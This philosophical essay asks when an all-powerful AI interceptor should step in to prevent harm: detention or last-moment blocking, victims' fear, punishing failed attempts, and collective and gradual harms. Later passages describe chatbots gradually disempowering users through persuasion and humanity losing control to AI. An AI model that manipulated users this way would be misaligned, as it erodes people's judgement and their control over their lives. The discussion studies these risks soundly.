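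Once murder had disappeared, the voters who set the superintelligence's rules might find ordinary assaults intolerable and ask it to block those too, then threats, then insults. Each extension could look like a small step from the one before, but together they would create the world that C. S. Lewis described, which nobody had voted for as a whole.

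## Victims, wrongdoers and what follows a blocked attempt

Even an interceptor that never fails doesn't prevent all harm. It puts out the match at the workshop door, so nobody burns, but the former partner may have woken to the smell of petrol and seen who was outside. The arsonist, if he knew about the loft, has now tried to kill someone. The rule for choosing between detention and waiting counted the burden of stepping in and the fires that still happen, but it left out both of these harms.

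### Fear that money can't remove

Nozick asks why a society shouldn't allow assaults as long as the attacker pays for the damage. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think that person was lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I might break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he would spend the month afraid. Even if attackers also paid their victims for the fear, nobody would pay all the frightened people who were never attacked. Keeping the attacks secret wouldn't help, because people who know that the system allows attacks and hides them can't tell how much danger they are in.

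This argument seems to count against waiting, because waiting lets attacks begin. However, Nozick accepts that the argument fails if people aren't left afraid, and that fear may fade when the probability of harm is low enough. People who trusted the interceptor would have only the attempt itself to fear, but that could still frighten them a lot. A man lunging at you in the street is frightening even if something always catches his arm.

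A false alarm in Hawaii gives some idea of how long such a fright lasts. In January 2018 the state's emergency agency mistakenly warned of an incoming ballistic missile, and 38 minutes passed before the all-clear. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* describes a study of 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii. The anxiety in their tweets rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes while they waited, and for some it stayed high for at least two days after they learned there was no missile. Some didn't know whether to believe the correction. According to *The Psychologist*, the effect seemed to last longest in people who had been least anxious beforehand.

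People with a reliable interceptor might calm down sooner than the Hawaiians, who had no protection. But some near misses do lasting damage. In *A national study of the psychological impact of bank robbery*, Hansen and Elklit found that 11.1 per cent of Danish bank staff exposed to a robbery had acute stress disorder a week later, and 6.2 per cent had post-traumatic stress disorder after six months. Robbers generally want the bank's money, so many of these employees had probably been threatened but not injured.

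The former partner would also have to keep sleeping in the place where it happened. In *Psychological Distress Among Domestic Burglary Victims*, Kunst and Hoek (2023) explain that many people regard their home as an extension of themselves, so an intrusion can shatter their sense of safety. Across ten studies, the damage burglars did and how victims judged the police response both appeared to affect distress. This gives some reason to expect a blocked fire to upset victims less than a real one, but the studies are old and the review doesn't compare attempted burglaries with completed ones.

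The rule can include the harm v that a blocked attack still does to the victim by adding p × s_l × v to the left side. With the reliable interceptor from the arson example, waiting is still better than detention if v is below about 58 units, on a scale where the fire does 1,000. A bad night is probably well below that, but years of post-traumatic stress might not be.

### Whether to warn the man in the loft

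If someone tells the former partner on Monday that his workshop may burn on Friday, nine times out of ten he will spend the week afraid of a fire that nobody would have tried to start. He may never trust the suspected arsonist again, or he may attack him first. But if nobody tells him, he will face a one in 200 chance of a fire on Friday without knowing that someone has accepted this risk on his behalf to protect the suspect's freedom.

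A late warning that gives the man in the loft something useful to do may be the best compromise. A message on Friday afternoon could advise him to sleep elsewhere that night without naming anyone. He would be afraid for hours instead of days, and the arsonist would lose nothing. With the loft empty, the interceptor could also wait longer before acting. But if the interceptor failed only once in a million attempts, the man's risk would be one in ten million, and the warning would probably do more harm than good.

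### Sparing the arsonist

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it. Even someone who thinks this goes too far could agree that it is bad for a man to have tried to burn someone alive. A friend who foresaw the attempt would want to prevent it for his sake as well as the victim's.

One reply is that this treats him like a child, because the decision is his and so is the guilt if he decides badly. Detention also takes the decision away from the nine men in ten who would have chosen not to attack. This is a good objection to detention but not to visits from a mediator. If her visits lower the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, she spares one man in 50 from making an attempt and leaves all 50 free to choose.

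The arsonist may also lose much more of his liberty if the interceptor waits, because a court may send him to prison for the attempt. The table uses the same one-in-ten chance that he goes through with it, and assumes that he won't try again later if he is detained until Saturday.

| What happens | Chance that he is locked up | Time locked up | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention until Saturday | 100% | 2 days | 2 days |
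| Interception, then release | 0% | None | None |
| Interception, then two weeks in custody | 10% | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| Interception, then ten years in prison | 10% | 10 years | 1 year |

On average, waiting takes less liberty from these men than detention only if the sentence for a blocked attempt is shorter than 20 days. This average doesn't show that detention takes two days from all ten men, whatever they would have done, while prison takes ten years only from the one who chose to attack. People who think a deserved sentence does him no wrong won't add up the days this way. But anyone who defends waiting as the gentler option has to say what will happen to him after he is stopped.

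### Dee and Dum

Courts usually punish failed attempts less severely than successful ones. David Lewis (1989) asks why in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and gets the death penalty, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. They were equally wicked and dangerous, and punishment is meant to deter both. Nobody can deter success separately from the attempt, because a person who tries to kill makes no further choice about whether to succeed.

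Moral luck means that how much blame someone deserves can depend on things outside their control. In an example from Pomona College, you feel relieved if your car just misses someone and terrible if it hits them. Lewis thinks that calling this moral luck only names the problem. He finds another kind easier to understand, in which two people would both turn wicked if tempted but only one is tempted. Unlike Dee and Dum, those two end up acting differently.

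If a mediator settles the quarrel on Tuesday, the would-be arsonist is lucky in the second way, because he never tries to burn the workshop. Foam on the doorstep makes him lucky only in the way Dum is, because he still makes the attempt and it fails. If Lewis is right that Dee and Dum are equally guilty, interception saves the victim but leaves the arsonist as guilty as if the fire had spread.

Lewis considers several defences of the lighter sentence for failed attempts. One is that if success brought no extra punishment, a man who had missed would have nothing to lose by shooting again. Lewis answers that the law could punish two attempts more than one. Another is that people who succeed have usually tried harder. Lewis agrees that courts should punish wholehearted attempts more severely, but thinks success is poor evidence of effort, since carefully planned attempts can fail while careless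 ones succeed.

Lewis then constructs a better defence, in which the law punishes a risk with an equal risk. A man whose shot had an 80 per cent chance of killing draws from ten straws, eight of them short, and is executed if he draws a short one. Lewis changes this lottery in steps. The draw takes place before the trial, the winners serve a short prison sentence, and a re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws. Finally, the crime itself replaces the re-enactment, so the criminal loses the lottery if his victim dies. This is the present system, and in a sense it treats Dee and Dum alike, because both faced the same lottery.

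Lewis suspects the system is unjust anyway, but can't explain why. In Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), a student objects that Lewis shows at most that such a lottery is acceptable, and that this gives nobody a reason to want one.

With a perfect interceptor, every attacker would win the lottery, so courts would never impose the heavier sentence, and the most determined killer would be treated as leniently as Dum. Courts would also have to decide what counts as the risk an attacker imposed. If the interceptor is hidden, the actual chance that the former partner will die is close to zero, but the arsonist may be sure that the workshop will burn. It seems more sensible to punish him for the risk he thought he was taking with someone's life, since he did nothing to make the attack safe.

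The former partner has a complaint too, even if he slept through the attempt. Lewis says that Dee violates his victim's rights not to be harmed and not to be endangered, while Dum violates only the second. If the interceptor were perfect, the arsonist would violate neither right. But he still tried to destroy his former partner's home, and the partner has good reason to want to know that before doing business with him again.

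### The morning after

Anyone who restrained the arsonist before Friday would have been acting only on a forecast. By Saturday he has poured the petrol and dropped the match, which is enough for an attempt under any of the legal tests. Holding him now still restricts him in advance of any second attack, but it is also a response to what he has done.

The attempt also makes the forecast more accurate. Suppose 1,000 men have grudges like his, 100 of them attack, and half of those would try again after being blocked. Detaining all 1,000 beforehand would confine nine harmless men for every attacker. Detaining only the 100 after their blocked attempts would confine as many men who would have given up as men who would have tried again.

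The strength of the evidence depends on how the interceptor stopped him. If a guard grabs his wrist, he can claim that he was about to put the match away, but he can't claim that if he drops it onto the petrol and foam smothers the flame. What he does next is also evidence. A man who sits down on the kerb and weeps is probably less dangerous than one who tries again by reaching for another match, or by dialling his bomb's number a second time, as Mohamud did.

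Letting him go without a word would usually be a mistake. At the least, someone should tell him what stopped him, so that he doesn't think he failed by chance, and that it will be there next time. If he seems likely to return, the police can hold him overnight and a court can then order him to stay away from the workshop. The mediator can still try to settle the quarrel, though the former partner may no longer want to meet him. A court can decide on punishment later, after hearing his side. It could follow Lewis's suggestion and add a penalty for each further attempt, so that a man who has been stopped once still has a reason not to try again.

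### A drone instead of a prison

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined another response in his books about the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation that very powerful AIs look after. Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that this civilisation has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get milder versions.

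Elon Musk made a similar proposal at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025. Electrek's *Elon Musk says let criminals out of prison* (2025) quotes his suggestion to give offenders a free Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, which would follow them around and stop them from committing crimes. They could otherwise do anything they liked, and he thought this might replace prisons. Tesla had not yet launched a commercial version of the robot, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk says Tesla's robot could follow people around to stop crime*.

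A slap-drone would watch the arsonist, who has already tried to hurt someone, instead of a whole city, and would act only if he attacked. He could keep his job, see his family and walk past the workshop. The drone would also protect the people around him, whereas inmates in many prisons attack one another. But neither he nor anyone he visited would have any privacy.

In the Culture, the drone arrives only after somebody has died. If a general interceptor blocks the first attempt, that attempt can justify assigning a drone before anyone dies. The drone would add a second layer of protection. If each layer failed independently once in 20 attempts, a second attack would succeed once in 400. The two layers would be less independent if one company ran both, and Electrek notes that Musk has spoken of wanting control over an "enormous robot army".

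The philosopher Joseph Heath, writing in Sci Phi Journal, asks why a society with slap-drones would need a criminal justice system. One reason is that somebody has to establish who committed the crime before a robot follows a person for life. Another is that being followed is itself a punishment, even though the offender can still move around freely. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, explains that the drone's presence reminds everyone of what he did, so he gets few invitations and suffers a "social death". His neighbours decide how severe that is, and he can't appeal to them as he could to a court.

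A court would also struggle to know when to remove the drone. Ten years without incident with the drone following him would be stronger evidence that the arsonist had changed than ten such years in a cell, because he would have had opportunities to attack. But he would also have known that an attack would fail. The court could ease the restriction gradually, perhaps by having the drone follow him only near the workshop, and see how he behaved elsewhere.

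### Whether protection encourages attempts

People who expect an interceptor to stop them might take risks they would otherwise avoid. Economists have studied a similar effect in road safety. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out its benefits. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Both studies provide little evidence about arsonists because arsonists, unlike most drivers, want to cause harm.

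Court-ordered breath-testing locks block hundreds of thousands of attempts to drive after drinking each year, so people still try even when they expect a machine to stop them, though some may only be checking whether they have sobered up. The count can't show whether the locks make people try more often.

Some attackers might also enjoy the challenge. Lewis speculates that people may fear losing a game of chance more than losing a game of skill, even when the odds are the same. If so, an attacker who thinks he can outwit the interceptor may be harder to deter than one who thinks its failures are random.

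If the interceptor fails once in 20 attempts, attempts would have to rise more than twentyfold to cause more fires than having no interceptor. A much smaller rise would increase fear. If attempts rose from 100 to 300 a year, there would be 15 fires, compared with 100 without an interceptor, but 285 other people could wake to find someone at the door with petrol.

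## Harms with no final act to intercept

Anyone who sets fire to a workshop has to drop a match or do something similar, so an interceptor knows what to wait for. Some serious harms have no such moment, and blocking any single act would not prevent them.

The murder of Julius Caesar is a borderline case of a harm with no final act to intercept. Tomlin (2022) imagines five people stabbing him at once, each badly enough to kill him, so blocking Brutus alone would not have saved him. But an interceptor could have stopped all five attackers, because the acts were violent and happened together. Waiting to intercept works much less well when the harm comes from acts that look harmless or are years apart, or from no act at all. The formula for choosing between detention and interception doesn't fit such harms either, because it starts from the chance that a particular act will begin.

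### A child nobody feeds

Suppose a father who lives alone with his baby becomes depressed and stops feeding her. An interceptor that waits for him to do something harmful won't act before she dies. To save her, it has to feed her, send someone who will, or make him do it.

Although there is no final act to intercept, there is a latest hour at which food and water can still save her life. Waiting until then would be cruel, because she would be hungry and frightened for hours only to give her father longer to change his mind.

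Forcing someone to do something usually takes away more freedom than stopping him from doing one thing. An arsonist who is stopped from setting a fire on Friday evening can still do almost anything else, while an order to spend the evening feeding a child would leave him no choice. Bringing the baby a bottle restricts her father much less than forcing him to feed her, though somebody has to enter his home. But she also needs someone to hold her and talk to her every day, and a father forced to do this may do it badly. If he doesn't recover, a relative or foster parent may have to take over, which would restrict him far more than a nurse's visits in the first week.

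The interceptor also has to know who has a duty to care for the child. The neighbours don't feed her either, and a list of forbidden acts gives no reason to treat her father differently.

### Control built from small acts

The *Serious Crime Act 2015* created an offence in England and Wales that consists of a pattern of behaviour, which is repeatedly or continuously controlling or coercing a partner, former partner or relative. A person commits the offence only if the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim and the person knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers enough alarm or distress to substantially disrupt everyday life. The maximum sentence is five years.

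Suppose a man asks his girlfriend to text him whenever she arrives somewhere. A month later he offers to manage her wages, then starts sulking when she sees her sister. By the end of the year she has no money of her own, has lost touch with her family and asks his permission to go out. If an interceptor had blocked one of his texts, he could have telephoned instead. The College of Policing warns officers that such behaviour often looks routine and may have a meaning for the victim that nobody else can see.

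Some of the same acts can be kind. For example, a man who manages money for his wife with dementia has a defence under the Act if he believed he was acting in her best interests and behaved reasonably, unless he made her fear violence.

The offence of controlling or coercive behaviour is not complete until the victim has suffered a serious effect, so waiting for the crime does not prevent the harm. According to the UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), guidance for the police and other agencies, a single occasion is not enough to establish the offence, and two incidents ten years apart probably aren't either. Some victims understand what happened to them only later. Police recorded 41,626 of these offences in the year to March 2022, up from 4,246 five years earlier, though much of the rise may come from officers learning to recognise the pattern.

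An interceptor could work on the effects instead. It could return the woman's wages, give her a phone her boyfriend can't read, tell her what it has noticed, and help her leave if she wants to. But according to the guidance, control often intensifies when a relationship ends, and the risk to the victim's physical safety rises.

### What counts as an immediate risk

The European Court of Human Rights considered a case of this kind in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021). As LSE's *Kurt v Austria* recounts, a woman and her children had suffered years of violence from her husband, whom a court had convicted of causing bodily harm and making threats. In May 2012, while seeking a divorce, she told the police that he had choked and raped her and was threatening to kill her and the children. The police took his keys and barred him from the home the same day. Three days later he took his son out of class with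 the teacher's permission and shot him.

Under the court's case law, the authorities must take protective measures once they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. The judges held that officials should interpret "immediate" in light of the tendency of domestic violence to recur and get worse. A risk can be immediate even if nobody can predict exactly when and where the next attack will come.

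A majority still found that Austria had done enough, because the authorities had seen no sign of a deadly risk to the boy. Seven judges dissented, saying they could not understand why the boundaries of a barring order would deter an unstable man who might be prepared to kill his own children.

The court took a much narrower view of detention. The police may detain someone purely for prevention only if they are stopping a specific offence, with a known time, place and victim, and only for a very short time. The two examples the judges cited lasted four and eight hours. Holding the arsonist from Thursday to Saturday on a forecast alone would last far longer. So the duty to protect someone can begin well before there is any power to detain the person threatening them.

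The mother argued that the police should have held her husband in custody over the crimes she had already reported. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* notes that the court relied on the Austrian courts' finding that the decision not to detain him was lawful.

An interceptor at the school could have stopped the murder at the last moment, but the family would still have lived through years of fear.

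### Persuasion over many conversations

An adviser can also gain control over someone without threatening them or even telling an obvious lie. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, distinguishes this from ordinary deference. Following a chatbot's recipe is harmless, but a conversation can do harm if it distorts a person's picture of reality or leads them to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values.

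*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a measure of the loss:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can now expect to achieve

Suppose a woman could have achieved 80 per cent of her career goals without advice. If she can expect to achieve only 60 per cent after 200 conversations, she has lost 20 percentage points. The measure uses her original goals, so she doesn't count as better off just because she has learned to want less.

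On average, each conversation took away a tenth of a point, so blocking any one would have made almost no difference. In the model, an external limit on the adviser's influence also limits part of the loss. Such a limit could protect her without anyone having to decide which conversation went too far.

### The 601st release

Many people can also cause a harm together. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called such a harm accumulative if no single person's action would be enough to cause it. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, gives the example of car exhaust and argues that several leading theories of rights can't justify protecting people from accumulative harm.

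Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* retells a purer case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, the Harmless Torturers. A thousand people each turn a dial by one notch, increasing the electric current through a victim. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but together the turns cause excruciating pain. Parfit suggested that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky replies that if someone's turn makes no difference, it is unclear why it belongs to the set.

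An interceptor can lock the dial at zero without settling that dispute, because nobody has a good reason to torture the victim. The problem is harder when each contribution does some good.

Suppose each of 1,000 farmers around a lake can save one unit of expense by releasing one unit of fertiliser run-off. The lake can absorb 600 units. Above that, algae poison the town's drinking water and do 5,000 units of harm. An interceptor that waits until the last safe moment lets 600 farmers release their run-off and stops the 601st. Nobody falls ill, but the 601st farmer was only trying to do what the other 600 had already done.

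The interceptor also removes a reason for farmers to hold back their run-off. Kagan (2011) argues that where a threshold exists, each contribution has some chance of crossing it. Suppose a farmer thinks the number of others who release run-off is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. There is then a one in 1,000 chance that exactly 600 will, so her own release has an expected harm of five units, more than the one unit she saves. If the farmers know that the interceptor will always block the 601st release, that expected harm falls to zero, and the saving gives each of them a reason to release run-off before the others do.

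Sharing out the 600 units in advance would prevent the rush.

| How to share 600 units | What each farmer gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | One unit, if quick enough | The slowest 400 bear the whole burden |
| Equal shares | 0.6 of a unit | Useless if nobody can release part of a unit |
| Lottery | A 60 per cent chance of one unit | Some losers may need the release more than the winners |
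| Sale | Whatever they can afford | Richer farmers can outbid poorer ones |

Caney distinguishes between sharing greenhouse gas permits fairly and sharing the emissions themselves fairly. The two can differ if people may sell their permits. If farmers had equal shares they could trade, those who needed to release more could pay others to release less.

Fairness is a stronger argument under a cap than in Parfit's case. Nefsky imagines a group pushing a car uphill, including one person who is only as strong as a two-year-old. His effort would make no difference, so it is hard to call it his fair share. But under the cap, a farmer who gives up her unit leaves it for somebody else, and a farmer who takes two units deprives somebody of one.

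A separate question is how harshly the interceptor may treat the 601st farmer. *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers* considers people who would each inflict a tiny harm on many victims. It suggests that some may be liable to be killed in the victims' defence and others not, partly because of what other people are doing. In the lake case, closing a valve is too mild to raise this problem, but breaking the farmer's arm would raise it.

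### A dial with no right place to stop

Many harms lack the lake's exact threshold. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a person who chooses to wear a device that gives constant electric shocks. In the version that *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman) discusses, she receives $100,000 each time she turns the device up one setting, and she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so accepting the money always seems sensible. After 1,000 increases, she would have $100 million and be in such pain that she would gladly return it all.

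An interceptor that jams the dial at setting 400 can't show her that turning it to 401 would hurt. But if the interceptor lets her go on every time for that reason, she will reach 1,000.

Some philosophers think she is mistaken about the settings. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy to let her try the settings in different orders and describe the pain. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next setting 4 per cent of the time, which would be evidence that the second is slightly worse. With enough such evidence, she could estimate where the extra pain stops being worth the money.

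Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now. They add that a similar puzzle arises even when people know the risks. Suppose each cigarette had an independent one in 200,000 chance of causing cancer. Someone who smoked 20 a day for 30 years would have about a two in three chance of getting it. But the risk from the next cigarette would never change, so if the first was worth smoking, the last would be too.

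Their own solution treats goals such as finishing a good book as "vague projects", which have no definite point of completion. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, so a little more pain is a little worse. In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson suspects that the puzzle is only a form of the old paradox about how many grains make a heap. Portmore argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that there may be some turns the self-torturer ought not to make, even if every further turn satisfies her preferences better than stopping.

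According to White (2017), the most common answer is that she should decide at the outset where to stop and keep to it. White considers this incomplete, partly because it needs to explain why she shouldn't change the plan later. It is still the most attractive answer for an interceptor. If she chooses 200 as her limit before the first shock and asks the interceptor to enforce it, the limit is her own choice, even though the number is arbitrary. She may beg for one more turn when she gets there, but unless she has learned something new, she could have foreseen her reason for wanting it when she chose the limit.

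A dial that turned both ways would remove most of the problem, because she could go too far and come back.

### Knowledge that nobody can take back

Suppose a biologist discovers a cheap way to make a common virus deadly and emails a draft paper to 50 colleagues for comments. Scientists often share drafts, and she means no harm. If each colleague has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Once the method is public, nobody can make its readers forget it.

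An interceptor could wait for the final act of anyone who later uses the method to kill. But it would then have to stop everyone who tries, for as long as the method works. If it can't do that reliably enough, its last safe chance to intervene is just before the biologist sends her email.

Unlike the man who hides a timer in the workshop, she has made no harmful choice by then. The harm depends on a stranger's later decision to make the virus. Even Nozick's weaker principle, which permits stopping wrong decisions and dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision, seems to protect her from being stopped. This is a serious weakness, at least where a stranger's decision could kill millions and nobody could be sure of stopping it.

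An interceptor might have to act still earlier. If a researcher is likely to describe her discovery to a friend over lunch, the last safe moment may come before she runs the experiment, when even she doesn't know what she would be revealing.

### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile AI system. As AI takes over more of the work that keeps economies and governments running, people may lose influence over both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds no single agent or defining event behind this kind of loss. It describes a path on which AI displaces workers until many can't afford basic necessities, and concludes that much of the protection must come from managing how society adopts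 AI and meeting people's economic needs.

Suppose a city's benefits office has 40 officials who know how to run it without AI. The city automates their work, and five of them retire each year. Running the office without AI again would take at least 15 of them, so the city loses that option when the 26th retires. That official has done nothing except retire, so forcing him to stay would be absurd, and it would single him out just as closing the valve singled out the farmer. Training a new official whenever one retires would keep the automation reversible.

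*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It therefore separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. In an office run entirely by AI, the risk of permanent loss may be low if 40 people could take over tomorrow.

The point of no return may be hard to recognize in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It notes that Kulveit and colleagues list finding the tipping points as a research priority, and it suggests tracking trends over long periods.

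The prediction is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios, which it says all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled, or voters reacted strongly enough to losing their jobs, people might recover their influence before the loss became permanent.

A superintelligence would be an odd guardian against this danger, because letting it decide how much power people could hand over to AI would already transfer a lot of power to it.

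### Rules for when to step in

Four rules seem worth testing on these harms: dividing up a safe total in advance, stopping people at the last point when the harm can be reversed, continually repairing the effects, and offering help early.

| Harm | Shared cap | Last reversible point | Continuous repair | Early help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected child | Doesn't apply | Leaves her hungry too long | Feed and care for her | Treat her father's depression |
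| Coercive control | No amount is acceptable | Hard to identify | Restore her money and contacts | Help her leave safely |
| Polluted lake | Works if the total is measurable | Singles out the 601st farmer | Clean the water | Pay for cleaner methods |
| Dangerous knowledge | One leak may be enough | Hold back the paper | Develop a vaccine | Advise her before the experiment |
| Loss of influence | Limit the powers AI may hold | Hard to recognise | Keep training officials | Plan for displaced workers |

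A cap works best when people contribute to the same measurable total and each has a good reason to contribute. It also has to allow for uncertainty about the limit. If scientists knew only that the lake's limit was between 500 and 700 units, a safe cap would be 500, and farmers might give up 200 harmless releases.

Repair restricts people least, if somebody can pay for it. If cleaning up a unit of run-off costs half a unit, all 1,000 farmers can release theirs and share the cost of removing 400, at 0.2 units each. If it costs three units, the cleaning costs more than the extra releases are worth. Repair can also let a wrongdoer carry on. If a man takes money from his girlfriend every month, replacing it helps her but doesn't free her from him.

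Early help is usually worth trying first, for the same reason as the mediator's visit to the arsonist. It is weakest against dangerous knowledge, because an adviser may be unable to give the biologist useful advice without knowing what she is about to discover.

That leaves restraint at the last reversible point for harms that nobody can repair. An interceptor would regard holding back the biologist's paper as a last-moment intervention, because the next chance may be too late. It looks to her like early restraint, or something worse, because she doesn't intend the harm, and the reason for stopping her is less obvious to her than it would be to an arsonist stopped at the door.

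Her one advantage over him is time for a hearing. A journal can hold her paper for a month while independent reviewers hear her side. They might let her publish the finding without the method. If they decide against her, the people she has protected could compensate her for the lost work, as Nozick proposed for those under preventive restraint.
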